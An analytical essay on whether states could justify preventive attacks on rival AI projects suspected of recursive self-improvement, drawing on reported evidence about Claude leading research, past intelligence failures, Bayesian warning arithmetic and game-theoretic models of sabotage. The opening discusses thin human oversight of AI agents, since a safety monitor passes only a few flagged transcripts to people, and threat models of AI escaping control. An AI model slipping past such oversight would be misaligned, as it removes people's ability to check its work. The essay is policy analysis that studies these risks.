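The analyst who reports a breach starts with how quickly Claude's role grew, from leading almost none of the research to leading a quarter of it in six months. About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, several times the number needed to meet Hendrycks's "thousands". METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further acceleration, and it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold that its safety policy calls "dramatic acceleration". Human checks also look thin, since Anthropic's monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and passes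 only about 50 of the most serious cases to people. This analyst thinks a government will act too late if it waits until no humans are left in the process.

The other analyst reports no breach, because the red line concerns fully autonomous research and Anthropic found none. At the "leads" level, a person still sets the task and supervises it. METR found human researchers in control and traced much of the acceleration to their use of AI as an assistant. The 50 cases a week come from a safety monitor and do not show how closely researchers direct the work. This analyst might also cite the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who called Anthropic's June essay a "bait and switch" because the company had shown faster coding under human direction rather than a system improving itself. Tom's Hardware similarly complained that the essay did not separate the effect of self-improvement from the effects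 of more compute, more data and human research. METR's November findings partly address this complaint, but they concern one company and the public cannot check most of the evidence.

By the definition that Hendrycks and colleagues use, the second analyst is right that the recursion had not begun. The first analyst is making a forecast, and any attack it might justify would be preventive. Neither has misread a figure. They disagree about whether a project crosses the line when the recursion begins or when it gets close, and more data of the same kind would not settle that. The share of work that Claude leads could rise to 95% without a breach if people still chose the problems and judged the results. A breach could also occur without any change in the chips or the power supply, if managers began to approve the agents' proposals without reading them.

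### What a decision to attack would need

Before attacking a project over recursive self-improvement, a government would need evidence from inside it. It would need internal records showing that AI systems were choosing, running and judging the research on their successors, and a second source confirming that the records were genuine. It would also have to connect this work to particular buildings. An agent's messages may pass through an office in one city while the model runs in another, and a company can move the work between data centres without moving any equipment. The evidence would also have to be recent, because Anthropic's figure rose from under 1% to 26% between one February and the following August.

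A state may not even know its rival's aims. In the CNAS report, Stokes considers four interpretations of whether China is pursuing AGI and concludes that its approach is best understood as a messy, still-developing mix of all four. He adds that AGI has not so far guided China's AI community as it has Silicon Valley's. An American analyst who assumed that every large Chinese data centre was meant for developing superintelligence would be attributing an American company's ambitions to China.

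The agencies in the invented case have nothing close to inside evidence. Their satellite images and electricity estimates could support a claim that the site holds more chips than the rival declared, which would matter if the two governments had agreed on a limit. The researchers' silence and the ambiguous conversation are reasons to investigate further. An insider who could say what the machines were working on and who was checking their results would be more useful than all of this evidence, if the agencies could judge whether the insider was telling the truth.

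## When intelligence on weapons programmes was wrong or disputed

Governments have judged secret nuclear, chemical and biological programmes on similar evidence, and in some cases the facts later became known. In the four cases below, leaders considered or ordered an attack while their intelligence was wrong, thin or contested. These cases can show how such errors happen, but they are not a fair sample for estimating how often they happen, because correct assessments attract fewer inquiries.

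### China, 1963 and 1964

In January 1963 McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, told the head of the CIA that Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China would be intolerable. In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, Burr and Richelson (2000) found from declassified records that officials went well beyond discussing an attack on the Chinese programme, although Bundy later claimed that the White House had only talked about it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff listed options ranging from sabotage by Taiwan's Nationalist government to air strikes and a tactical nuclear weapon. By December they had completed a plan for a conventional air attack on the nuclear sites.

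China made its first bomb from uranium enriched at Lanzhou, but American analysts had assumed it would use plutonium, as other nuclear powers' first bombs had. In March 1963 a U-2 spy plane photographed a heavily guarded complex at Baotou, in northern China. It was a uranium-processing plant, but the analysts concluded that it contained a plutonium reactor because it looked like a French one. The Americans had first photographed the Lanzhou site in 1959, but their arms control officials thought the building was too small, with room for about 1,800 of the 4,000 compressor stages that weapons-grade uranium would require. Taiwan's intelligence service believed that Lanzhou was already active in 1963, but nobody in Washington seems to have taken the report seriously.

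The mistake affected the choice of targets. In September 1963 Kennedy asked Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's president, whether planes could carry 300 to 500 commandos as far as Baotou. A successful raid there might have delayed later bombs, but it would have left the Lanzhou plant running, which produced its first weapons-grade uranium in January 1964.

The analysts did admit to large gaps in their knowledge. In July 1963 they expected a test in early 1964 at the soonest, and more probably later in 1964 or in 1965, but added that an undiscovered reactor could make one possible at any time. Burr (2014), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*, describes how Richard Ewing of the State Department objected to another hedge, a paragraph about China possibly turning radical. He thought the analysts had included it only so that they could later claim to have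 warned of it. An estimate that fits almost any outcome gives little help to a leader deciding whether to attack.

In August 1964, satellite photographs showed a tower and instrument bunkers at Lop Nur, in the far west of China. CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964) concluded that this was a nuclear test site that could be ready in about two months. On balance, the analysts still expected no test until after the end of the year, because they believed the supposed reactor at Baotou could not have made enough plutonium. They recognised that it was odd to prepare a site with no bomb to test, and suggested that the Chinese had perhaps started early because the place was so remote, or that parts of their programme were running ahead of others. The analysts needed these explanations, which were reasonable, only because they were so sure of their reasoning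 about plutonium.

Two scientists who advised the CIA told it that the plutonium assumption was a mistake. Allen Whiting, a China specialist at the State Department, thought a test was close, partly because an agent had reported that Premier Zhou Enlai had told Mali's leader to expect one in October. On 15 October Ernest Zellmer of the CIA signed a memo that withdrew the August judgement and predicted a test within six to eight months. China exploded its bomb the next day. Debris in the air showed that the bomb contained uranium. According to Burr, the State Department's analysts still could not work out in November where the uranium had come from.

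President Johnson had decided against an unprovoked American attack a month before the test. He faced an election and wanted to avoid a war with China, and Soviet leaders had shown no interest in joint action. He may also have known that Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, had argued in April that an attack could miss undiscovered sites, would gain perhaps four or five years, and might bring retaliation against Taiwan or American bases.

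The planner wrongly thought China might never be able to complete the Lanzhou plant. His advice still held up, because it rested mainly on a forecast that a China with a few bombs would remain cautious. A Pentagon office disagreed, warning in October 1964 that by 1980 any serious conflict with China might kill 100 million Americans. Burr and Richelson judge that the planner's forecast proved far more accurate than the worst fears of Kennedy and Bundy.

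It would be harder to be so calm about superintelligence. The planner could tolerate a few Chinese bombs because the United States had far more, but people willing to attack a rival's AI project fear that its success would make existing deterrents useless.

### The al-Shifa factory, 1998

On 20 August 1998, thirteen days after al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, American cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. American officials said that a soil sample from near the factory contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999) reported that the sample was supposedly collected two months before the attack and analysed a month later. Officials disclosed little else. According to The New York Review of Books, the CIA had concluded that only VX production could explain so much EMPTA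 in the sample.

In April 2000 President Clinton read that the CIA had disciplined staff over the mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and asked whether the agency had picked the wrong target in Sudan too. Two of his National Security Council officials drafted a reply defending the strike, *Response to the President Concerning the Al-Shifa Target* (Clarke and McCarthy, 2000). The draft calls the evidence "incomplete, but persuasive" and shows how much of it depended on soil analysis.

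The agencies had judged that al-Shifa belonged to Sudan's Military Industries Corporation, which ran the country's chemical weapons work and had received money from Osama bin Laden. They based this judgment partly on the soil sample and partly on bin Laden's ties to the corporation, then used it to connect the factory to bin Laden. If the sample was wrong, they had much less reason to believe that the factory was involved in chemical weapons or connected to him.

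They did have some separate evidence. A defector who had managed money for bin Laden claimed that bin Laden had invested in the factory, and another source alleged that he owned it. But Clarke and McCarthy admit that officials did not know at the time of the strike that the factory had passed to a businessman, Salah Idris. Later sources called Idris a front man for bin Laden, while a few denied any link. The draft also mentions contacts between the factory and Iraqi officials involved in making VX. The factory had an innocent reason to deal with Iraqi officials, because it had agreed to sell Iraq veterinary medicines under a United Nations programme, though it never delivered the medicines.

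Tests that Idris commissioned after the strike found no weapons chemicals at the site. In 1999 the American government released his frozen assets instead of defending the freeze in court. The Christian Science Monitor's *Bomb first, ask questions later?* described persuasive evidence that the factory made medicines. If Sudan was making chemical weapons, it may have been doing so elsewhere in Khartoum. The Los Angeles Times (1998) reported that UN inspectors had suspected a smaller, more heavily guarded site in the city, and a former bin Laden associate later testified about chemical weapons work at a different compound.

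Tests after an explosion cannot prove that a chemical was never there, and some former officials still defended the al-Shifa strike. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks of September 2001, found that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment. It also thought the nature of the al-Shifa evidence had probably contributed to later hesitation over using force against bin Laden.

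### Iraq, before 1991 and in 2002

Before American agencies overestimated Iraq's weapons programmes, they had badly underestimated its nuclear programme. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, the American-led coalition had two nuclear sites on its target list. Inspectors later found more than twenty. They also found that Iraq had been enriching uranium with an electromagnetic method that the Americans had largely abandoned after the Second World War and that few analysts had thought to look for.

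In October 2002, shortly before Congress voted on authorising war, US intelligence agencies produced a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons in under three weeks. They stated with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was continuing, and in some areas expanding, its banned programmes. They had moderate confidence that Iraq did not yet have a nuclear weapon but would probably have one between 2007 and 2009. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear programme, finding no convincing case that Iraq was trying to rebuild it.

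The nuclear argument relied heavily on high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq was buying in large numbers. CIA analysts thought they were parts for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Centrifuge specialists at the Department of Energy thought the dimensions were wrong and that the tubes were more likely to be for artillery rockets. After the war, investigators concluded they were for rockets. The department had still agreed, on other grounds, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, so anyone who read only the overall verdict would have missed its doubts about the main physical evidence.

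The agencies relied mostly on an Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball for their intelligence on biological weapons. He had sought asylum in Germany and told German intelligence that Iraq was making germ weapons in trucks. The American Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports from him, although only one American official had met him before the war. Three other sources seemed to support his account. The agency had already identified one of them as a fabricator and issued a warning, but others still used his report. Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, presented the claim about the trucks to the UN Security Council in February 2003. In 2011 Curveball admitted that he had made the story up.

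The official American inquiry, led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman, found in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. The president's daily briefings repeated the same few reports so often, under dramatic headlines, that they gave an impression of many sources. The apparent increase in activity at suspected chemical weapons sites in 2002 may also have been only an increase in pictures, because American satellites had begun to photograph those sites more often.

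The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the agencies' conclusions, though it had no authority to examine how politicians used them. In Britain, Lord Butler's 2004 inquiry criticised the government for leaving important caveats out of its pre-war dossier. Butler also saw signs that analysts had overreacted to earlier mistakes, including their failure to see how much Iraq had been doing before 1991. They had learned from that failure that a lack of evidence could mean good concealment, so by 2002 their theory that Iraq was hiding something had become hard to disprove.

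UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no stockpiles. In March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded two weeks later. Inspections can therefore reach the right answer without preventing an attack if leaders have already made up their minds or no longer trust a clean result.

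Charles Duelfer, who led the search for weapons after the invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and destroyed its hidden chemical weapons that year. Saddam Hussein wanted sanctions lifted, which required convincing the UN that the weapons were gone. But he also wanted Iran, which he had fought for eight years, to believe that he might still have them. Some of his generals were surprised to learn shortly before the war that he had none. Duelfer thought that Saddam had hoped to restore some of his weapons programmes once sanctions ended, so the Americans were partly right about his intentions.

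The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has questioned whether Saddam was bluffing. In *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), she argues that Iraq had hidden so much in the early 1990s that it could not easily tell the whole truth later. Each admission exposed an earlier lie and gave inspectors reason to expect more. Lower-level officials also hid things from their superiors. Both accounts may be partly right. If she is right, a government can look guilty even when it is clumsily trying to prove its innocence.

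### Al Kibar, 2007

In the spring of 2007 Israel showed the Bush administration photographs taken inside a building at Al Kibar, in the desert of eastern Syria. American agencies had already noticed the building in satellite images but could not tell what it was for, partly because Syria had hidden its shape behind extra walls and a false roof. The photographs showed parts of a reactor similar to one that North Korea had used to make plutonium.

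American analysts had high confidence that the building was a nuclear reactor but only low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme. They had found no plant for separating plutonium from the reactor's fuel and no sign of work on a warhead. When officials explained this to reporters in April 2008, they said they did believe the reactor was for weapons, since it had no power lines and was poorly suited to research. "Low confidence" described how little direct evidence the analysts had, so a leader would have been wrong to read it as "probably not".

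Vice-President Cheney wanted the United States to bomb the reactor, but President Bush refused. In his memoir *Decision Points*, Bush writes that he told the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless US intelligence agencies said it had a weapons programme. He proposed exposing the reactor publicly and demanding that Syria dismantle it. Olmert considered the threat too serious to wait, and Israeli aircraft destroyed the building on 6 September 2007. Both governments had seen the same photographs and agreed that they showed a reactor, but they disagreed about how much more they needed to know before attacking. The Americans were concerned about repeating their recent intelligence failure in Iraq, while the Israelis were concerned that Syria might build a bomb.

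Syria did not retaliate. It cleared the wreckage, put up a new building on the site and insisted that the old one had been an ordinary military facility. IAEA inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and found particles of processed uranium, which Syria blamed on the Israeli bombs. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. Its board reported Syria to the UN Security Council, which took no action.

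Supporters of the strike point out that the Islamic State seized the area in 2014 and might have captured the reactor if Israel had not destroyed it. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities gave inspectors more access. In 2025 the IAEA reported that samples from one of three sites it had linked to the reactor contained more particles of processed uranium, which the new government could not explain. This finding strengthens the case that Syria had a wider nuclear effort. Israel was right about the reactor, but no inspector has publicly identified a plutonium separation plant or a warhead project, so the reactor's military purpose remains a strong inference.

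### Which of these errors could recur with AI

Dual-use equipment would be a worse problem with AI. Engineers could measure the aluminium tubes and compare them with rockets and centrifuges, and analysts who had seen inside Al Kibar could have little doubt that it was a reactor. Analysts could not tell in the same way what the chips in a data centre were used for. An agency might therefore reach a verdict similar to the American one on Al Kibar, with high confidence in its count of the chips and low confidence about what they do. A leader would then have to decide which judgement mattered more.

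Analysts could also count one source several times. In the invented case, the estimates of the site's electricity use and of its chips may both come from the same satellite images. If a newspaper published one of these estimates and the second agency cited the newspaper, the leader might think three sources agreed. This mistake is especially easy to make with published figures on AI, because many journalists and officials quote the same few research groups. Closer surveillance could also mislead analysts, as it may have done in Iraq. A government that began photographing Chinese data centres every day would notice many deliveries and building works it had missed before, and its analysts could mistake these for an increase in activity.

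Analysts might also expect a rival to follow their own country's route, which is partly why they missed China's uranium and Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment. An American intelligence service that looks for one giant data centre, because American companies build them, might overlook a project that is spread across many smaller sites or uses a more efficient method. DeepSeek-R1 has already surprised Washington in this way. After such a surprise, officials may treat the next ambiguous building as proof of another hidden advance, as their predecessors did in Iraq. A public mistake could instead make them slow to believe a sound warning.

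Deliberate ambiguity would probably take a different form with AI. If Saddam was bluffing, he was trying to impress Iran, but the Americans were watching too. To impress investors and recruits, an AI company may exaggerate how much of its research it has automated, and foreign intelligence analysts will also read its claims. The company's government might hint at secret capabilities to discourage an attack. Braut-Hegghammer's argument could apply if a company, for purely commercial reasons, had secretly bought more chips than an agreement allowed. It might be afraid to admit this because its rivals would then wonder what else it had hidden.

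Finding out afterwards who was right may also be harder. Debris from the Chinese test revealed the bomb's material within days, and uranium particles still provided evidence in Syria eighteen years after the strike. An intelligence recursion would leave no comparable residue. If bombs destroyed the storage drives, or the owner wiped them, investigators would find only the ruins of a data centre, which would look much the same whether it had been used to train a commercial model or for an intelligence recursion. As with al-Shifa, the attacker could keep insisting it had been right, and the victim might never be able to prove otherwise.

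## The arithmetic of attacking on a doubtful warning

The leader in the invented case has a warning that may be false. To act on it sensibly, the government needs to know how likely it is that the rival has begun an intelligence recursion, and how likely that would have to be before an attack made sense. The arithmetic is simple, but nobody knows the true inputs, so the numbers below are invented for illustration.

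### What a warning is worth

Suppose the base rate is 5%, meaning that 5% of large, secretive data centres like the suspicious one house a recursion. Suppose also that an agency examining such sites raises the alarm at 80% of those that house a recursion and at 10% of those that don't. These alarm rates probably overstate the agency's accuracy, since outsiders can see so little of what chips are doing.

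Among 1,000 such sites, 50 would house a recursion, and the agency would raise the alarm at 40 of those and at 95 of the 950 innocent sites. Only 40 of its 135 alarms would be right, so a single warning means about a 30% chance of a recursion. The chance is this low, even though the agency catches 80% of recursions, because innocent sites are so much more common than guilty ones. A leader who hears the 80% figure could easily mistake it for the chance that a warning is right.

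Odds make it easier to account for further reports. Before any warning, the odds of a recursion are 1 to 19. A warning is eight times as likely when there is a recursion as when there isn't, so it raises the odds to 8 to 19, or about 30%. A second warning of the same quality multiplies the odds by eight again, to 64 to 19, or about 77%. This holds only if the second agency reached its view independently, from sources that would not fail for the same reasons. If it relied on the first agency's source, its warning adds nothing and the probability stays at about 30%. Several reports on Iraq's weapons could amount to little more than one for this reason.

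The absence of a warning is also evidence. The agency gives no warning for 20% of guilty sites and 90% of innocent ones, so when it gives none, the odds that a site is guilty fall to two-ninths of what they were.

| Evidence | Chance of a recursion |
|---|---|
| No agency has looked yet | 5% |
| One all-clear | 1% |
| One warning | 30% |
| Two warnings from the same source | 30% |
| One warning and one independent all-clear | 9% |
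| Two independent warnings | 77% |

In the invented case, one agency is alarmed and the other is not. If they had worked independently, the leader could put the chance of a recursion at about 9%. But because they studied the same file, they disagree mainly about how to interpret it, and the leader learns less from their disagreement than the table suggests.

Two agencies might agree about the quality of the evidence but start from different base rates. An agency that thinks 1% of such sites house a recursion should put the chance at about 7% after one warning, while an agency that starts from 20% should put it at 67%. Analysts who suspect a nuclear programme can count earlier ones, but nobody has a list of earlier recursions, so the base rate is a judgement about how AI will develop. People who already expect superintelligence soon will find the same warning much more convincing.

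### Several watchers

An innocent project may have more than one rival watching it. If three rivals each have an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If each rival has that 10% chance every year, independent from year to year, the chance over five years is about 79%.

Rivals who all rely on the same satellite pictures would raise fewer separate false alarms. But when they were wrong, they would tend to be wrong together, and each might treat the others' alarm as confirmation. Whether a false alarm leads to an attack depends on how sure a government wants to be before it acts, so an innocent project's safety depends most on the rival that needs the least evidence to attack.

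### How sure a government would have to be

Let p be the probability of a recursion, L the loss the government fears if the rival succeeds, s the chance that an attack would prevent that loss, and C the cost of attacking, which the government incurs whether or not the rival is guilty.

If the government does nothing, its expected loss is pL. If it attacks, it pays C, and it still suffers L if there was a recursion and the attack failed. Its expected loss is then C + p(1 − s)L. Attacking is better when

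pL > C + p(1 − s)L

which simplifies to

p > C / (sL)

Suppose an attack would itself cause a loss of 20, has a 50% chance of success, and is meant to prevent a loss of 100. The threshold is then 20 / (0.5 × 100), or 40%. One warning is not enough to meet it, but two independent warnings are. This seems sensible, and it gives a government good reason to seek a second source.

If the feared loss rises to 1,000 and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to 4%. That is below the base rate of 5%, so by this rule the government should attack even if it has received no warning. It should also attack if it has one warning and an independent all-clear, since the chance is then 9%. If an agency had examined the site and found nothing, and there were no warning, the chance would be 1.2% and the government should hold back. But at a feared loss of 4,000 the threshold is 1%, and the government should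 attack even then.

The leader's decision therefore depends far more on L, which nobody can measure, than on the evidence. A leader convinced that a rival's success would mean permanent subjugation will give little weight to what analysts conclude from electricity bills and intercepted calls. A threshold of 4% would also require an intelligence service to tell a 3% chance from a 5% chance, which none can do reliably.

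However, anyone who raises L should also raise C, because someone who counts subjugation as a loss of 1,000 should presumably count a nuclear war as a loss of about the same size. If an attack has a 5% chance of starting such a war, C rises from 20 to 70 and the threshold from 4% to 14%. With a 20% chance of war, C is 220 and the threshold is 44%, slightly higher than in the first calculation. The people who fear superintelligence most may therefore still have reason to wait for good evidence, unless they think a war is unlikely. The value of s is also disputed, and an attack that only delays a rival prevents only part of the loss.

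### Why a promise may not be enough

The rule treats the rival as a fixed danger, but a threatened rival can bargain, hide its work and change its plans. Political scientists have built models of preventive war that allow for this.

Most models of preventive war build on James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist explanations for war*. War destroys things that both sides value, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon asked why states sometimes fail to reach one. Part of his answer is the commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to honour a bargain later.

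Suppose two governments dispute something worth 100 a year for two years, and each would lose 10 by fighting a war. This year the first government has a 70% chance of winning a war, which would settle the matter for both years. Fighting now is worth 130 to it (70% of 200, less 10) and 50 to its rival. Both would do better to divide the 200 peacefully, with 140 for the first government and 60 for the rival. But next year the rival will be stronger, and the first government's chance of winning will fall to 20%. A war over the remaining 100 would then be worth only 10 to the first government, so the rival would have no reason to offer it more than that. Even if the rival gives up everything this year, peace is worth at most 110 to the first government, so it does better to attack now. The rival would be willing to promise it 40 next year to avoid the war, but nothing would force the rival to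 keep that promise.

In this account, the two governments fight even though neither is mistaken about anything and both know that power is about to shift. Superintelligence would be an extreme case, since a state that had it might never need to keep a promise again. But Fearon doubts that AGI would bring a shift on that scale. In his chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that even a state with huge economic and conventional military advantages could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. In terms of the threshold rule, he thinks L is smaller than a frightened leader might suppose.

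### When the rival can hide what it is building

Most large and rapid shifts in power come from something a state has chosen to build. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) shows that the commitment problem does not cause war if everyone can see the state start to build and its enemies have time to attack before it finishes. The state expects that building would lead to an attack, so it does not start, and peace holds.

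This may be the best theoretical support for MAIM. If AI research were perfectly visible, the threat of sabotage could prevent a recursion without anyone carrying it out. But the result depends on visibility, and outsiders looking at a data centre do not have it.

A state that can build a weapon in secret may be tempted to present its enemies with a finished one. Its enemies know this and may attack without conclusive evidence. Denials do little to reassure them. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* observes that Iran has always called its nuclear programme peaceful, but would say the same if it were not. More surprisingly, Debs and Monteiro conclude that the more effective preventive attacks are, the more likely states are to launch them against countries that are not arming.

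The worked example shows how that can happen if the rival chooses how often to risk a secret recursion, instead of the base rate being fixed at 5%. If the rival did so often, the government would attack on every warning, and the rival would do better to stop. But if it never did so, the government would ignore warnings, and the rival could safely start. Provided that an attack would hurt the rival enough, the two sides settle between these extremes, where the probability after a warning equals the threshold and the government is indifferent between attacking and not attacking.

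With L at 100 and s at 0.5, the threshold is 40%, so 60% of the attacks hit innocent projects. If better weapons raise s to 1, the threshold drops to 20%. The rival then starts fewer recursions, because cheating has become more dangerous, but 80% of the government's attacks hit innocent projects. A government that looked only at how often its rivals cheated would miss this rise in the share of mistaken attacks.

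Sarah Kreps, writing in the same volume as Fearon, argues that the greatest danger lies in a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states know little about each other's capabilities, and that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed itself is the danger, because it makes developers cut corners on safety and security. Debs and Monteiro's model supports Kreps on transparency but gives no reason to want speed, since visibility deters a project's owner only if others have time to stop the project.

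### Waiting, and refusing inspectors

The threshold rule compares attacking now with never attacking, but a government can also wait, watch and attack later. Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe model the decision over time in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016). In their model, one state can work towards nuclear weapons over many periods, while the other sees its efforts and progress only imperfectly. The watching state has less reason to fight while the programme seems far from success, so its estimate of the rival's progress matters as much as its estimate of the rival's intentions.

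In the example with L at 1,000, suppose even a guilty rival has only a 2% chance of finishing within six months. After one warning, waiting that long adds about 3 to the government's expected loss (0.3 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000). An immediate attack brings a loss of 20 and has a 70% chance of hitting an innocent project. If six months of further investigation are likely to reveal the truth, waiting is clearly better, although under the threshold rule the government would attack at once.

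But this works only if the government knows that the rival is far from finishing, which would be hard to tell if the recursion had begun gradually. Waiting is also worse if the rival uses the time to harden its sites or copy its models elsewhere.

Inspections could provide the missing evidence. *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) studies a state that may or may not be building a bomb and an enemy with an imperfect intelligence system. The suspected state can prove its innocence by opening its facilities, but doing so has a downside, and only the state knows whether that downside is large or small. If it refuses full inspection, the enemy decides whether to attack.

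Jelnov and colleagues find that an enemy with less accurate intelligence is strongly inclined to attack, while one with highly accurate intelligence is less inclined, even though it would be surer of its target. They also find that, with both sides acting rationally, the enemy can attack a state that has built no bomb but refuses inspection, even when the enemy's intelligence correctly reports that there is no bomb.

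A refusal to admit inspectors is evidence too, so it can push the estimated chance of a recursion above the 40% threshold. If every guilty AI developer would refuse inspectors, and half of all innocent ones would also refuse to protect their trade secrets, a refusal doubles the odds of guilt. After one warning, it raises the chance of a recursion from 30% to 46%, even if the company is innocent and refused for ordinary commercial reasons. If inspections were less intrusive, more innocent companies would accept them, and a refusal would become better evidence of guilt.

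Some states might even want to be attacked. In a follow-up, *Confronting an Enemy with Unknown Preferences*, Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2018) consider the possibility that a state without a bomb hopes to provoke an attack to win support at home and abroad. When a state refuses inspectors, its enemy cannot tell whether it is trying to provoke an attack or deter one. A government seems unlikely to sacrifice expensive data centres for sympathy, but it might accept losing one if it had others.

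A state that doubts a rival's intentions can also contain it, rather than attack or trust it. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that does not know whether a rising one is hostile. If the declining state trusts friendly gestures, a hostile riser can gain by faking them. The paper finds that limited containment, short of war, reduces that gain, so friendly behaviour becomes better evidence of friendly aims. The declining state can then avoid preventive war even during a large shift in power. American export controls on chips are a kind of containment. But the model concerns a riser's intentions, and many people who fear superintelligence think even a well-meaning developer could lose control of it.

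### What happens when researchers apply the models to AI

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) sets out a framework of conditions for preventive war but assigns no numbers to them. Their later version for RAND, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, lists four factors, as quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*: the nature of the expected shift in power, the effectiveness of different preventive strategies, the costs of those strategies, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

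These match the threshold rule fairly closely. Effectiveness is s and cost is C. L depends on the shift in power and on whether the rival would use its new strength to attack or make extreme demands. Burdette and Demelash think the danger is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. If AI instead spreads slowly through armies and economies, leaders may feel they have time to catch up.

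Like Mazarr, they recommend resilience, which lowers s. In the worked example with L at 1,000, cutting s from 50% to 5% raises the threshold from 4% back to 40%. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, points out that telling leaders how powerful AI may become gives them a reason to attack, a dilemma that MAIM also raises. Keeping leaders ignorant is unattractive too, and it would fail as soon as an AI system did something alarming.

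Other RAND researchers have modelled the race itself. In Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them will build AGI. The country that builds it gets A, and the other gets a smaller benefit, B. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still has a chance x, below one half, of getting there first. If either accelerates, both suffer a cost c from the added risk. The two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better to accelerate whatever the other does, when

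(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

For example, let A be 100, B be 20 and x be one quarter, so the left side is 20. If the added risk lowers each country's payoff by 10, both countries accelerate and get 50 each, although both would have got 60 by staying at the baseline pace. If the added risk lowers each payoff by 30, a country does best to be cautious when it expects its rival to be cautious, but it should still accelerate when it expects its rival to accelerate.

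False alarms matter in this milder case too. With the same numbers and a cost of 30, a country should stay cautious as long as it thinks the chance that its rival has accelerated is below one third. One warning as reliable as the one above would raise its estimate from the same 5% base rate to 30%, and a little more suspicion would start a race that neither side wanted.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. Caution then becomes easier to sustain if AGI seems distant and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime, because each country can punish the other's acceleration by accelerating in turn. They stress that such punishment works only if countries can detect acceleration. Their model explains why states might race, but it cannot show whether they would bomb each other because it has no option to attack. It also assumes that both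 countries have the same information and assess the risks and benefits alike.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, does include sabotage. The United States and China start in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation would give the highest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for both to sabotage each other. Each side does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so a warning about the rival doesn't change its choice. The threshold rule gave the same result once L was large enough.

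Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and the "wonder weapons" that AGI might produce, and finds that each makes the competition less stable. Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, find that repetition can help. So repeated play does not guarantee restraint, and its effect depends on what states gain or lose in each round. Root finds more hope in shared dangers, such as misuse, loss of control or the spread of AGI to others, which could give both countries a reason to cooperate as they accumulate. This fits the other RAND model, where a large enough shared harm turns the prisoner's dilemma into a game in which caution can last.

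### Whether MAIM has a stable equilibrium

Some critics claim that MAIM has no stable equilibrium. In an equilibrium, no player would gain by changing strategy alone. Mutual restraint under MAD is an equilibrium because retaliation is certain.

According to the "jackpot jinx" argument, which appeared within days of the MAIM paper in March 2025, the prize of superintelligence ruins this logic. Each state can cooperate by developing AI moderately, defect by racing for superintelligence, or attack its rival's project. Superintelligence could turn out terribly, but it could also bring almost unlimited abundance, so the argument treats the winner's payoff as potentially infinite. Sabotage only delays or degrades a project, so the loss from it is limited. Racing therefore beats cooperating, and attacking also looks better than cooperating.

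The argument depends too heavily on the infinite payoff. Any chance of an infinite prize has infinite expected value, which would mean that no threat, even of nuclear war, could deter anyone. Cooperation also has infinite expected value if it leaves any chance of reaching a good superintelligence later, in which case the model gives no reason to race.

The argument that a huge prize weakens deterrence is stronger when the prize is large but finite. In the earlier example, a 90% chance of sabotage, with a loss of 20 if it succeeded, was enough to make a state halt a project worth 100. If finishing is worth 1,000, the expected value of continuing is 82. To deter the state, its rivals would have to raise the loss from sabotage above about 111, or cut the project's chance of success well below one in ten. The larger prize therefore does weaken deterrence, but how much depends on its size and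 on how well sabotage works.

The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument, that the huge advantage of being first turns a stalemate into a race and tempts each side to launch an unfinished and unsafe AGI before the other can. It calls the present situation a "suicide region", where Washington and Beijing both understand the danger but fear each other's success more. It uses "preemption" to mean deploying first, not bombing a data centre. The argument also depends on the winner's lead being nearly permanent and the loser's position being fatal. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, even a large first-mover advantage need not force a race if the shared harm is larger, although fear of the other side could still start one.

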